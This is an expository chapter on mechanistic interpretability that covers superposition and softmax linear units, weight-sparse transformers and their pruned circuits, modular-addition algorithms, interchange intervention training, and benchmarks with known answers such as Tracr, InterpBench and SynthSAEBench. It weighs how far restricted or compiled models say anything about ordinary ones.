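Adding a component leaves the rest of a model free to work as it did before. Researchers can also restrict the whole model, so that it either has to compute in the form their hypothesis describes or is penalized for doing anything else. Any tidy structure they then find is partly a result of the restriction. They can learn more from how much the restriction reduces the model's performance, and from mistakes that the restricted model shares with unrestricted ones.

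### More features than neurons

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, mention one that fires for cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are a serious obstacle to interpretability because researchers can't tell from an active neuron alone which of these things the network has detected.

Superposition is the leading explanation. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and under this hypothesis a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

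A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and treating negative results as zero. If only A is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer correctly detects only A. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products for A and B are only 0.5 each. This interference does little harm if A and B rarely occur together. The first neuron now takes part in all three features, so it looks polysemantic.

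A network might instead have enough neurons for all its features, but nothing in training that pushes it to match each feature to a single neuron. Its neurons would still look polysemantic, but matching them one to one wouldn't hurt the network's performance.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, who were at Anthropic, tried to build transformers with less superposition by changing the activation function, the non-linear step inside each MLP. The usual function acts on each neuron separately. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

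SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

The function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight, and these weights sum to one across the layer.

In a layer of four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature that has a neuron to itself keeps almost all its strength. The input (2, 2, 2, 2) is a vector of the same length, but it becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter as long. A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength.

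To test whether this made neurons easier to understand, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly and took a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a gap that could easily be chance with 60 neurons in each group.

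Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about this measure. The judges saw only text that made a neuron fire strongly, and a neuron that follows one rule when it fires strongly may respond to quite different things when it fires weakly.

### What the cost revealed

Even if the neurons are as clean as they appear, they provide little evidence about ordinary models. SoLU weakens any feature spread over many neurons, so training should align features with neurons whether ordinary models spread them out to save space or by accident. The result could have failed to appear, but it was likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

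The effect on performance is better evidence. Aligning features with neurons should not hurt performance if ordinary models spread their features across neurons by accident, but it should if they do so to fit in more features than they have neurons. With no other change, SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models.

Elhage and colleagues then found that they could remove the cost by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU:

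f(x) = LN(SoLU(x))

LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so its output doesn't change when every number in a vector shrinks by the same factor. It can therefore return to full strength a spread-out pattern that SoLU has made faint, as long as no single neuron is firing strongly at the same time. With LayerNorm added, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

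They had added the LayerNorm hoping to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. They now think at least part of the benefit came from allowing superposition again, through small activations. To check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples of text on which one neuron, which seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", fired. After the LayerNorm, many more of its weak firings were unrelated to those words, as we would expect if small activations also represented other features. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the person sorting the examples was not blinded.

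Performance fell when SoLU made superposition difficult and recovered when LayerNorm made it possible again. This pattern would be less likely if superposition didn't help the models, but Elhage and colleagues rightly call the evidence circumstantial. SoLU might have hurt the models by making their activations too small, and LayerNorm might have helped by correcting that. A useful control would multiply the SoLU output by one constant, the same for every input. This would correct the average scale but leave activation patterns spread across many neurons small relative to the others. If performance still recovered, superposition would not be needed to explain the drop.

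SoLU's softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and the extra LayerNorm cancels that division, so the rest of the network would behave identically if the activation function were x * exp(x). But the judges looked at the values before the LayerNorm, where the division affects which snippets count as a neuron's strongest. The neurons may therefore look cleaner partly because of a division that has no effect on the rest of the network. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the new activation function wasn't responsible for the whole improvement.

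*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* now provides more direct evidence from an unrestricted model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Each of its 4,096 tokens has a direct connection to each of the 4,096 possible next tokens, almost 17 million connections in all. They all pass through a residual stream of 256 numbers, so the model can't set them independently. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. The natural explanation is that it is a side effect of useful connections that share the same 256 numbers.

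The direct connections come from the model's own weights, so this result could not have come from a learned dictionary. The study also extended the analysis to the attention layer and the MLP, using a second network to extract features. Removing the least influential 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But the helpful connections still seemed to outnumber the model's original parameters, so removing the interference did not reveal a small, simple network.

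### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restrict the connections instead of the activations. Their idea is that a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, approximates a much larger sparse network whose computations are untangled. If so, training a sparse network directly might produce the untangled version.

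After each ordinary update, the training method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the number of weights kept falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron then has so few connections that it is hard to spread a concept over many of them. The models also keep only about a quarter of their activations at each step.

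Researchers at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the trained model with a learned mask that switched individual neurons and channels (single coordinates of the vectors that pass between parts of the model) on or off. Everything switched off was fixed at its average value. They looked for the smallest set of these nodes that kept the loss on the task at 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

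One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

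On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with a similar overall loss. The restriction made much of this difference inevitable, because Gao and colleagues mainly measure size by counting edges, which are nonzero weights between nodes. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model will have about 100 edges between them and a sparse model only a few, even when both circuits contain the same nodes.

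Still, having few weights doesn't guarantee small circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned many of the weights from trained vision transformers, and their circuits generally grew, as measured by the number of nodes. Circuits in one dense model used 7.5% to 20.6% of the nodes, depending on how heavily the search penalized size, and those in the pruned versions were larger at every setting. These were image models, so the comparison with Gao and colleagues is loose, but the result suggests that a model has to be trained under the restriction to become simpler.

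### Counting brackets

The bracket-counting circuit is more interesting because it led to predictions about models the researchers hadn't restricted. The task is to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. One channel becomes active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, so its output is the average of that channel. The more opening brackets there are per token, the higher the average.
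3. A second head switches on only if the average is above a threshold, and then makes "]]" more likely.

This way of counting is somewhat flawed, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. The table shows the consequences, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
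| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 14 | 0.21 | "]]", wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]", wrong |
| Long nested list after a comment with six stray brackets | 8 | 48 | 0.17 | "]]", correct |

Gao and colleagues tested the sparse model on the kinds of text in the third and fourth rows, and it made both mistakes. For long lists they used the unpruned model. They then gave long nested lists to dense models of similar ability, which failed in the same way.

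This is the strongest evidence in the paper that we can learn something about ordinary models from the sparse ones. The researchers used a circuit in one sparse model to predict an odd mistake, then found the same mistake in dense models that weren't used to produce the circuit. The sparse training could not have caused the mistake in the dense models.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often dense models would fail on long lists anyway. Small language models often lose track of things over long stretches of text, and a model that counted brackets correctly but gradually lost the count would also fail. I expect many rival mechanisms to share this weakness, so the likelihood ratio is probably well below the 8 in the earlier adder example.

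The last row of the table describes a better test. If a dense model averages its brackets, stray brackets in a comment should raise the average and rescue it on a long nested list. A model that had merely lost track would have no reason to improve when someone adds more clutter. (A model that answers "]]" whenever it has seen many brackets would also pass, so the researcher should check that the number of brackets needed grows with the length of the text.)

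As another sign that sparse and dense models are similar, Gao and colleagues report that the same tokens are hard for both to predict. Token difficulty correlates about as strongly between sparse and dense models as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. But some tokens, such as the first letters of a new variable name, are hard for any model to predict, so the same tokens would probably be hard for both even if the two kinds of model worked quite differently.

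### Circuits that pruning creates

In February 2026 Jacob Drori replicated the main results with models trained on short English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of his three tasks, and on the third only some did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but he then showed that several of them were not what the full model was using.

Drori also tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. In sentences such as "when Leo ran home," the next word should be a pronoun that matches the name. Drori instead used the method to search for a circuit that produced "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task did require a larger circuit, but it should have required a much larger one.

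Because pruning searches through so many possible circuits, it can find one that performs a task in a way the full network doesn't. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and some of the resulting networks will do things the full network never does. Finding a small circuit that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the full network performs it the same way.

Another experiment used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". During pruning, the two names always had different genders, so two rules worked equally well, matching the gender of the first name or choosing the opposite gender to the second. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On those prompts the full model was right 81% of the time, compared with 89% on prompts with different genders, so it can't have been relying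 mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

In other cases, the parts had different roles in the pruned model. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the sentence in the full model, but equally to every token after pruning. The pruned head still gave the right answer only because its remaining value channels were close to zero except at names.

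Normalization seems to be part of the problem, as it was for SoLU. Pruning removes most of what the network writes to the residual stream, and the final normalization step then scales up what is left, so a few nodes that originally contributed little can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the normalization at the values it had in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in his larger model but worse in the smaller one.

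Drori says these results are about the pruning method and don't show that sparse training is a bad idea. He also set deleted nodes to zero for most of the project because that gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. He now suspects averages would have been more faithful. We therefore don't know how many of the original circuits have the same faults.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is weaker than causal scrubbing. They say that resampling the irrelevant parts, which is only one of causal scrubbing's requirements, was already much harder to satisfy than replacing them with averages. As their main extra check, they deleted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance. This shows that the circuit contains something the model needs, but the circuit could still combine its parts in a way the full model doesn't. The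 bracket-counting result is better supported, because the complete model itself failed on long lists.

### Interpreting one weight at a time

A method that leaves the model whole avoids most of these problems. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove a single weight from an MLP and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then uses those places to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

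They test the rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If CE₀ is the loss of the full model, CE₋ the loss without the weight and CE_f the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, then

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE₋ − CE₀)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and that restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.00005. The recovery, meaning the fraction of the increase that is undone, is then 0.875. A second test restores the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover very little. A rule passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

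They applied this to a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The strictest measure requires a rule to work reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
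| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. A conference abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These ranges match the figures for a single new sample.

Drori's pair is the best comparison, since both models have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. The difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, and this evidence doesn't depend on pruning. Weights in dense models tend to have smaller effects, which makes them harder to measure, but the sparse models still did better among weights with effects of similar size.

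Even so, most of the weights in the sparse models failed the strictest test, though some may have failed because the rules could only refer to nearby tokens. Those that passed have a description of when they matter, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that this doesn't show what they compute. For the use claim, the result has the same limitation as the cleaner neurons in SoLU models. We would expect dense weights to be hard to describe whether dense models perform the same computations in superposition or perform different ones.

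### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models to catch up. Companies therefore can't simply deploy sparse models instead, so the method's value for large models depends on whether sparse and dense models work alike enough for it to explain dense ones.

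They propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connecting the two with a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge i has an encoder fᵢ, which translates the dense model's activations hᵢᵈ into the sparse model's, and a decoder gᵢ, which translates the sparse activations hᵢˢ back. The decoder is linear, and the encoder is linear except that it keeps only the largest values.

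Besides the usual loss for predicting text, there are three others. One makes the translations accurate, using a normalized squared error:

Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ), hᵢˢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢˢ), hᵢᵈ) ]

The other two losses use hybrid models. In one, the dense model runs up to some point, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model computes the rest. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both losses measure how far the hybrid's prediction is from that of the dense model alone. A four-layer model has eight places to choose between a dense and a sparse part, which gives 256 possible mixtures, but training uses only those that switch once.

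A researcher can then change one channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. Gao and colleagues tried this twice. In the first test, they switched a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark from its double-quote value to its single-quote value, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines starting with words like "while", which end in a colon, from lines like "return True", which don't. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

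These tests show that a direction in the dense model's activations affects its output in the expected way. That is useful for controlling the model, but it falls well short of showing that the dense model uses the sparse model's circuit. Any model that closes strings correctly has to track which quotation mark opened them, and many different circuits could compute and use that information.

Bridges also introduce a circularity. When the researchers trained a sparse model on its own, any resemblance to a dense model was a discovery, but the bridge losses train the sparse model to resemble the dense one. One of these losses adjusts the sparse model and the bridge until the dense model's later layers give the right output from translated sparse activations. A successful steering test is therefore partly a test of whether this training worked.

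Bridges can still be useful, because the sparse model is supposed to match the dense one and training it to do so is not a flaw in itself. If the bridges were perfect, each sparse layer would do the same job as the corresponding dense layer, which rules out many ways for the models to differ. But two layers can do the same job by different steps, and real bridges match the layers only as well as training on ordinary text allowed. As with the powerful alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, we need evidence that the fitted connection didn't create the agreement by itself.

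The bracket-counting experiment suggests one test. A researcher could find a circuit in the bridged sparse model, work out an input on which that circuit should fail, and give that input to the dense model without using the bridge. The input should be unlike anything in the text used to train the bridge. Another test would be to bridge sparse models to two dense models that are known to solve a task in different ways, and see whether the sparse circuits differ accordingly.

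### When a restriction changes the algorithm

A restricted model can perform as well as an ordinary one and still work differently. The best-known example comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. They describe two algorithms, both of which begin with the Fourier features described earlier, which place each number n on a circle at (cos wn, sin wn).

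The clock algorithm adds the two angles and reads off the result. A network that adds angles using their coordinates has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention makes possible.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on this dial, and both midpoints are on the line that runs from 2 to 8 through the centre. Every sum has such a line, so the network only has to find which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is closest to. This requires absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

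The two algorithms give a possible answer c different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. The factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, and 0 for 1 and 7. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. A network can reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

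To see what decides between them, Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention pattern could depend on the input. They replaced the usual pattern M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J gives every position the same weight. With α = 1 this is an ordinary transformer, and with α = 0 attention is constant. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy. But the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b when attention was constant, as it should for the pizza algorithm, and much less when attention was ordinary. As α rose there was a fairly sharp change from one pattern to the other, and wider networks needed a higher α before it happened.

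If this is right, someone who simplified a transformer by fixing its attention would find a real algorithm and confirm that it explained the simplified model, but they would be wrong about the original, and measuring accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

This account has become controversial. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined whole groups of neurons that use the same circle. Just before the activation function, networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention arranged their inputs in nearly the same way, on the disc that results from adding the two points. Even a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published did this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that both kinds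 of network use the same method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out the right one.

I find the later evidence more convincing about what the neurons represent, because it covers far more networks and compares them directly. Zhong and colleagues did measure differences in output, but the later evidence makes it doubtful that those differences come from separate algorithms. If so, the network with constant attention was quite a good guide to the ordinary one. However, when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave the MLP the two numbers side by side instead of adding them first, the inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring, instead of a disc. They regard the disc as a flattened torus and so count both as one family. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends a lot on how finely we distinguish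 algorithms.

The same difficulty arises in comparing sparse and dense language models. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The overlap between the connections in the circuits of a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero was low, sometimes close to chance. The overlap between the models' ten most important attention heads was much higher. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties tends to pick the same heads in any two models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

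Low overlap doesn't prove that the two models use different algorithms either, since separately trained networks can carry out the same step in different heads. Comparing mistakes, such as the one both models make on long lists, avoids this problem because it doesn't require matching parts of one model to parts of the other.

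## Training a model to match an algorithm, and benchmarks with known answers

A sparse network, or one with constant attention, can still learn an algorithm that nobody predicted. Researchers can constrain a network further by writing an algorithm themselves and training the network to match it at each intermediate step. Once the training succeeds, finding the algorithm in the network is another guaranteed result, but researchers can use the network to check whether interpretability tools give the right answer.

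### Turning the test into the training target

Researchers had used interchange interventions to test finished networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, trained networks to pass the test. Their method is called interchange intervention training:

1. Write an algorithm for the task as a set of variables, and choose a part of the network to hold each one.
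2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it takes on the source, and note the answer.
3. Make the matching swap in the network.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network's output moves towards the algorithm's answer.

For a variable V, the loss adds up the differences over pairs of inputs:

Σ Loss( A(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)) )

Here A(b, s, V) is the algorithm's answer on base b when V takes its value from source s. Π(V) is the part of the network aligned with V, and N(b, s, Π(V)) is the network's output on b when Π(V) takes its value from s. If this loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, in the sense defined earlier.

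Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. The total is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. Suppose the algorithm's two variables are simply the two inputs, aligned with h₁ and h₂. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap the first variable. Both variables are now true, so the algorithm answers "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5. The total is 0.95, and the network answers "false".

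Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25%. A single training update raises it to 100% without changing the network's answer to any ordinary input. The perfect score shows that the update worked, but it can't show that networks trained only to give the right answers would pass the same test, which this network did not pass before the update.

### Same answers, different insides

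Like finding an induction head in a hand-set model, passing the test after this training supports only an existence claim.

One of the larger experiments used pictures of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. For example, if it is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the answer is the top-right digit. Geiger and colleagues removed certain digits from certain positions in the training data and tested the network on the missing combinations. An ordinary image network scored 99.1% in training and 0% on the test, while interchange training raised the test score to 93.9%. The architecture could therefore hold a general solution that ordinary training didn't find, which is some evidence against the claim that ordinarily trained networks use such a solution.

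The ordinary network also passed 88.8% of the swaps on its training data without being trained to. That score could have been low, so the evidence isn't circular, but it is weaker than it looks because the swaps took place in an early layer. Each quarter of that layer's activations depends mostly on the digit in the same quarter of the picture. Swapping a quarter is therefore almost the same as swapping the picture of the digit, and any network that is good at the task should handle that correctly. The result doesn't show that the network had already recognized the digit by that layer.

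The clearest warning comes from an experiment that fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding training examples labelled by the algorithm produced models that answered perfectly but did very badly on the interchange test. Interchange training produced models that did nearly perfectly on both the task and the test. A researcher who studied only the interchange-trained models would describe the others wrongly, at least for the part of the network where the swaps took place.

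### Parts outside the alignment

Interchange training swaps only the parts of a network that someone has aligned with a variable. The rest of the network can compute anything as long as those swaps produce the right outputs. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which is aligned.

Suppose, as an invented example of how this can go wrong, that the aligned node holds 3x, the other two hold x and 2 − x, and the output is the sum of all three. For an input of 1, the nodes hold 3, 1 and 1, and the output is 5. For an input of 4, they hold 12, 4 and −2, and the output is 14. Copying the aligned node from the second run into the first gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, as the algorithm requires. But copying the second node gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 instead of 5, although nothing outside the alignment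 should affect the output. A circuit-finding tool that correctly reported the second node would therefore be scored as wrong against the supposed answer key.

The strict version of the method adds a penalty for this:

Σ Loss( y_b, N(b, s, U) )

U is a part of the model with no counterpart in the algorithm, and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. Swapping U should not change that answer. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a swap changed the output. Many parts outside the circuit had large effects after ordinary interchange training but very small effects after strict training.

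Even strict training permits an unaligned part to contribute a constant. The original strict penalty swaps one unaligned part at a time, so two unaligned attention heads might back each other up. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore included each unaligned part in a swap with a probability of one half. They did this as a precaution and hadn't shown that such backups form.

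### Compiling a program into weights

Many of the algorithms come from a compiler. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates short programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to what attention heads and MLPs can do.

One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text x a c x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr works out which values each variable in the program can take and turns each operation into an attention head or an MLP from a hand-made library. It then arranges these in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. In the resulting model, one MLP marks every "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks over the current and earlier positions. The residual stream has 14 coordinates, of which 12 describe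 the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer.

In a compiled model, each variable has its own coordinates throughout the network, which nothing else may use. The correct interpretation is therefore known with certainty, but the model is very unlike a trained one. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix and penalized any departure from the original layer outputs.

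A compressed model for sorting numbers still reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original had a separate coordinate for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single quantity. So even this very limited training made the answer key unreliable.

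### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to get models that look more natural but still have known answers. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, 85 trained to match compiled programs and one trained to match a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. The main evaluation used 16 of the program models, each trained until it passed every ordinary and strict swap on a validation set.

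They checked how realistic their models were in two ways. For one task, they compared the weights in one MLP matrix. The distribution in their model was much closer to an ordinarily trained model's than the compiled model's was. They also ran ACDC, a tool that finds circuits by intervening on a network's connections, on all three kinds of model for 11 tasks, replaced whatever ACDC rejected with average values, and measured accuracy. As they varied ACDC's threshold, accuracy in their models followed accuracy in ordinary models more closely than accuracy in compiled models did.

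These checks make InterpBench a better testing ground than raw Tracr output. They don't show that an ordinary model would solve the task the same way, because two networks can have similar weight distributions and still run different algorithms.

The benchmark then compared five methods that score every connection, measuring how well the scores separate true connections from false ones. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts, and better than a variant that masks connections. It also did better than edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a connection. A version that estimates the gradients more carefully, using integrated gradients, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. In earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand, ACDC and subnetwork probing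 had scored about the same.

This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, though one of them, integrated gradients, performed well.

### When a benchmark shares a tool's assumptions

ACDC may have a further advantage because it and the benchmark use nearly the same definition of a circuit. Strict training defines the true circuit by intervention, so a part is outside it if swapping that part leaves the answer unchanged. ACDC also selects which parts to keep by intervening and checking the output. A high score therefore partly reflects the shared definition. This is a second kind of circularity, in which researchers build a tool's assumptions into the test of the tool.

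The location of variables in the model raises the same problem. In InterpBench's program models, each attention head in the compiled original corresponds to one head in the trained model, so a tool that searches for one variable per component suits these models by construction. In ordinary models, a variable may be spread over several heads or share a head with others. Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that several heads do the same job in the circuit researchers found in GPT-2 for identifying indirect objects.

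Suppose a tool finds 95% of mechanisms that keep one variable in each component, but only 20% of those that spread variables across components. It would score 95% on a benchmark containing only the first kind. That score would be accurate for the benchmark but badly misleading about an ordinary model. If only 30% of the ordinary model's mechanisms are of the first kind, the tool would find about 43% of all its mechanisms.

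The choice of programs can also make tools look better than they are. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add models for 30 more programs using InterpBench's method. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. Discarding the failures was right, but it means the benchmark contains only algorithms that could be trained into a transformer, and those may also be the easiest to find.

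### Hard-coded circuits and discovered ones

Compiled models can also help to check the standards by which researchers judge circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the idea that small subnetworks are responsible for a model's abilities. They applied the same three statistical tests to two circuits compiled by Tracr and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers:

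- **Equivalence.** The circuit on its own and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit. The bar was beating 90% of such connections.

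| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" tokens (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing code documentation (small transformer) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects (GPT-2) | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2) | fail | fail | fail |

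The two circuits discovered in GPT-2 were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the circuit that handles years, and about a fifth from the one that handles indirect objects, with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues take the results for the compiled circuits as support for the tests. This is a fair use of a known answer, because a good test shouldn't reject a correct circuit. However, a test that accepted everything would also have passed both compiled circuits. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't give significant evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often a bad circuit would pass. The failures lower down the table show that the tests can reject some circuits. To measure how reliably they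 reject bad ones, researchers could delete or add connections in a compiled circuit and see which versions still pass.

The results in the table could mean that trained models don't have neat circuits, or that the published circuits are incomplete or contain extra parts. A perfect circuit is easy to specify in a compiled model because the model is mostly zeros outside the circuit. Nobody knows the perfect circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2, or whether there is one.

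### Planting superposition

Tools for finding features need to be tested against a different kind of known answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained several circuits to run through the same MLP, hoping that its neurons would become polysemantic, but they ran out of time to check. They also noticed that if a sparse autoencoder trained on such a model failed to find the expected features, the autoencoder might be bad, or the training might not have planted those features.

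Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this by doing without a network. They generate activations directly from a list of features:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength cᵢ, and most of the cᵢ are zero. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can appear only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The correct features are known with certainty because they are there by definition.

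A sparse autoencoder assumes that activations follow this same formula, so the benchmark is circular in the way just described. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and use it to their advantage. Because the planted features are linear directions, the benchmark rules out one possible explanation for autoencoders' poor results on real language models, where features may not be linear directions. The best type of autoencoder still reached an F1 score of only about 0.88 at detecting the planted features, where 1 is perfect. Simple probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

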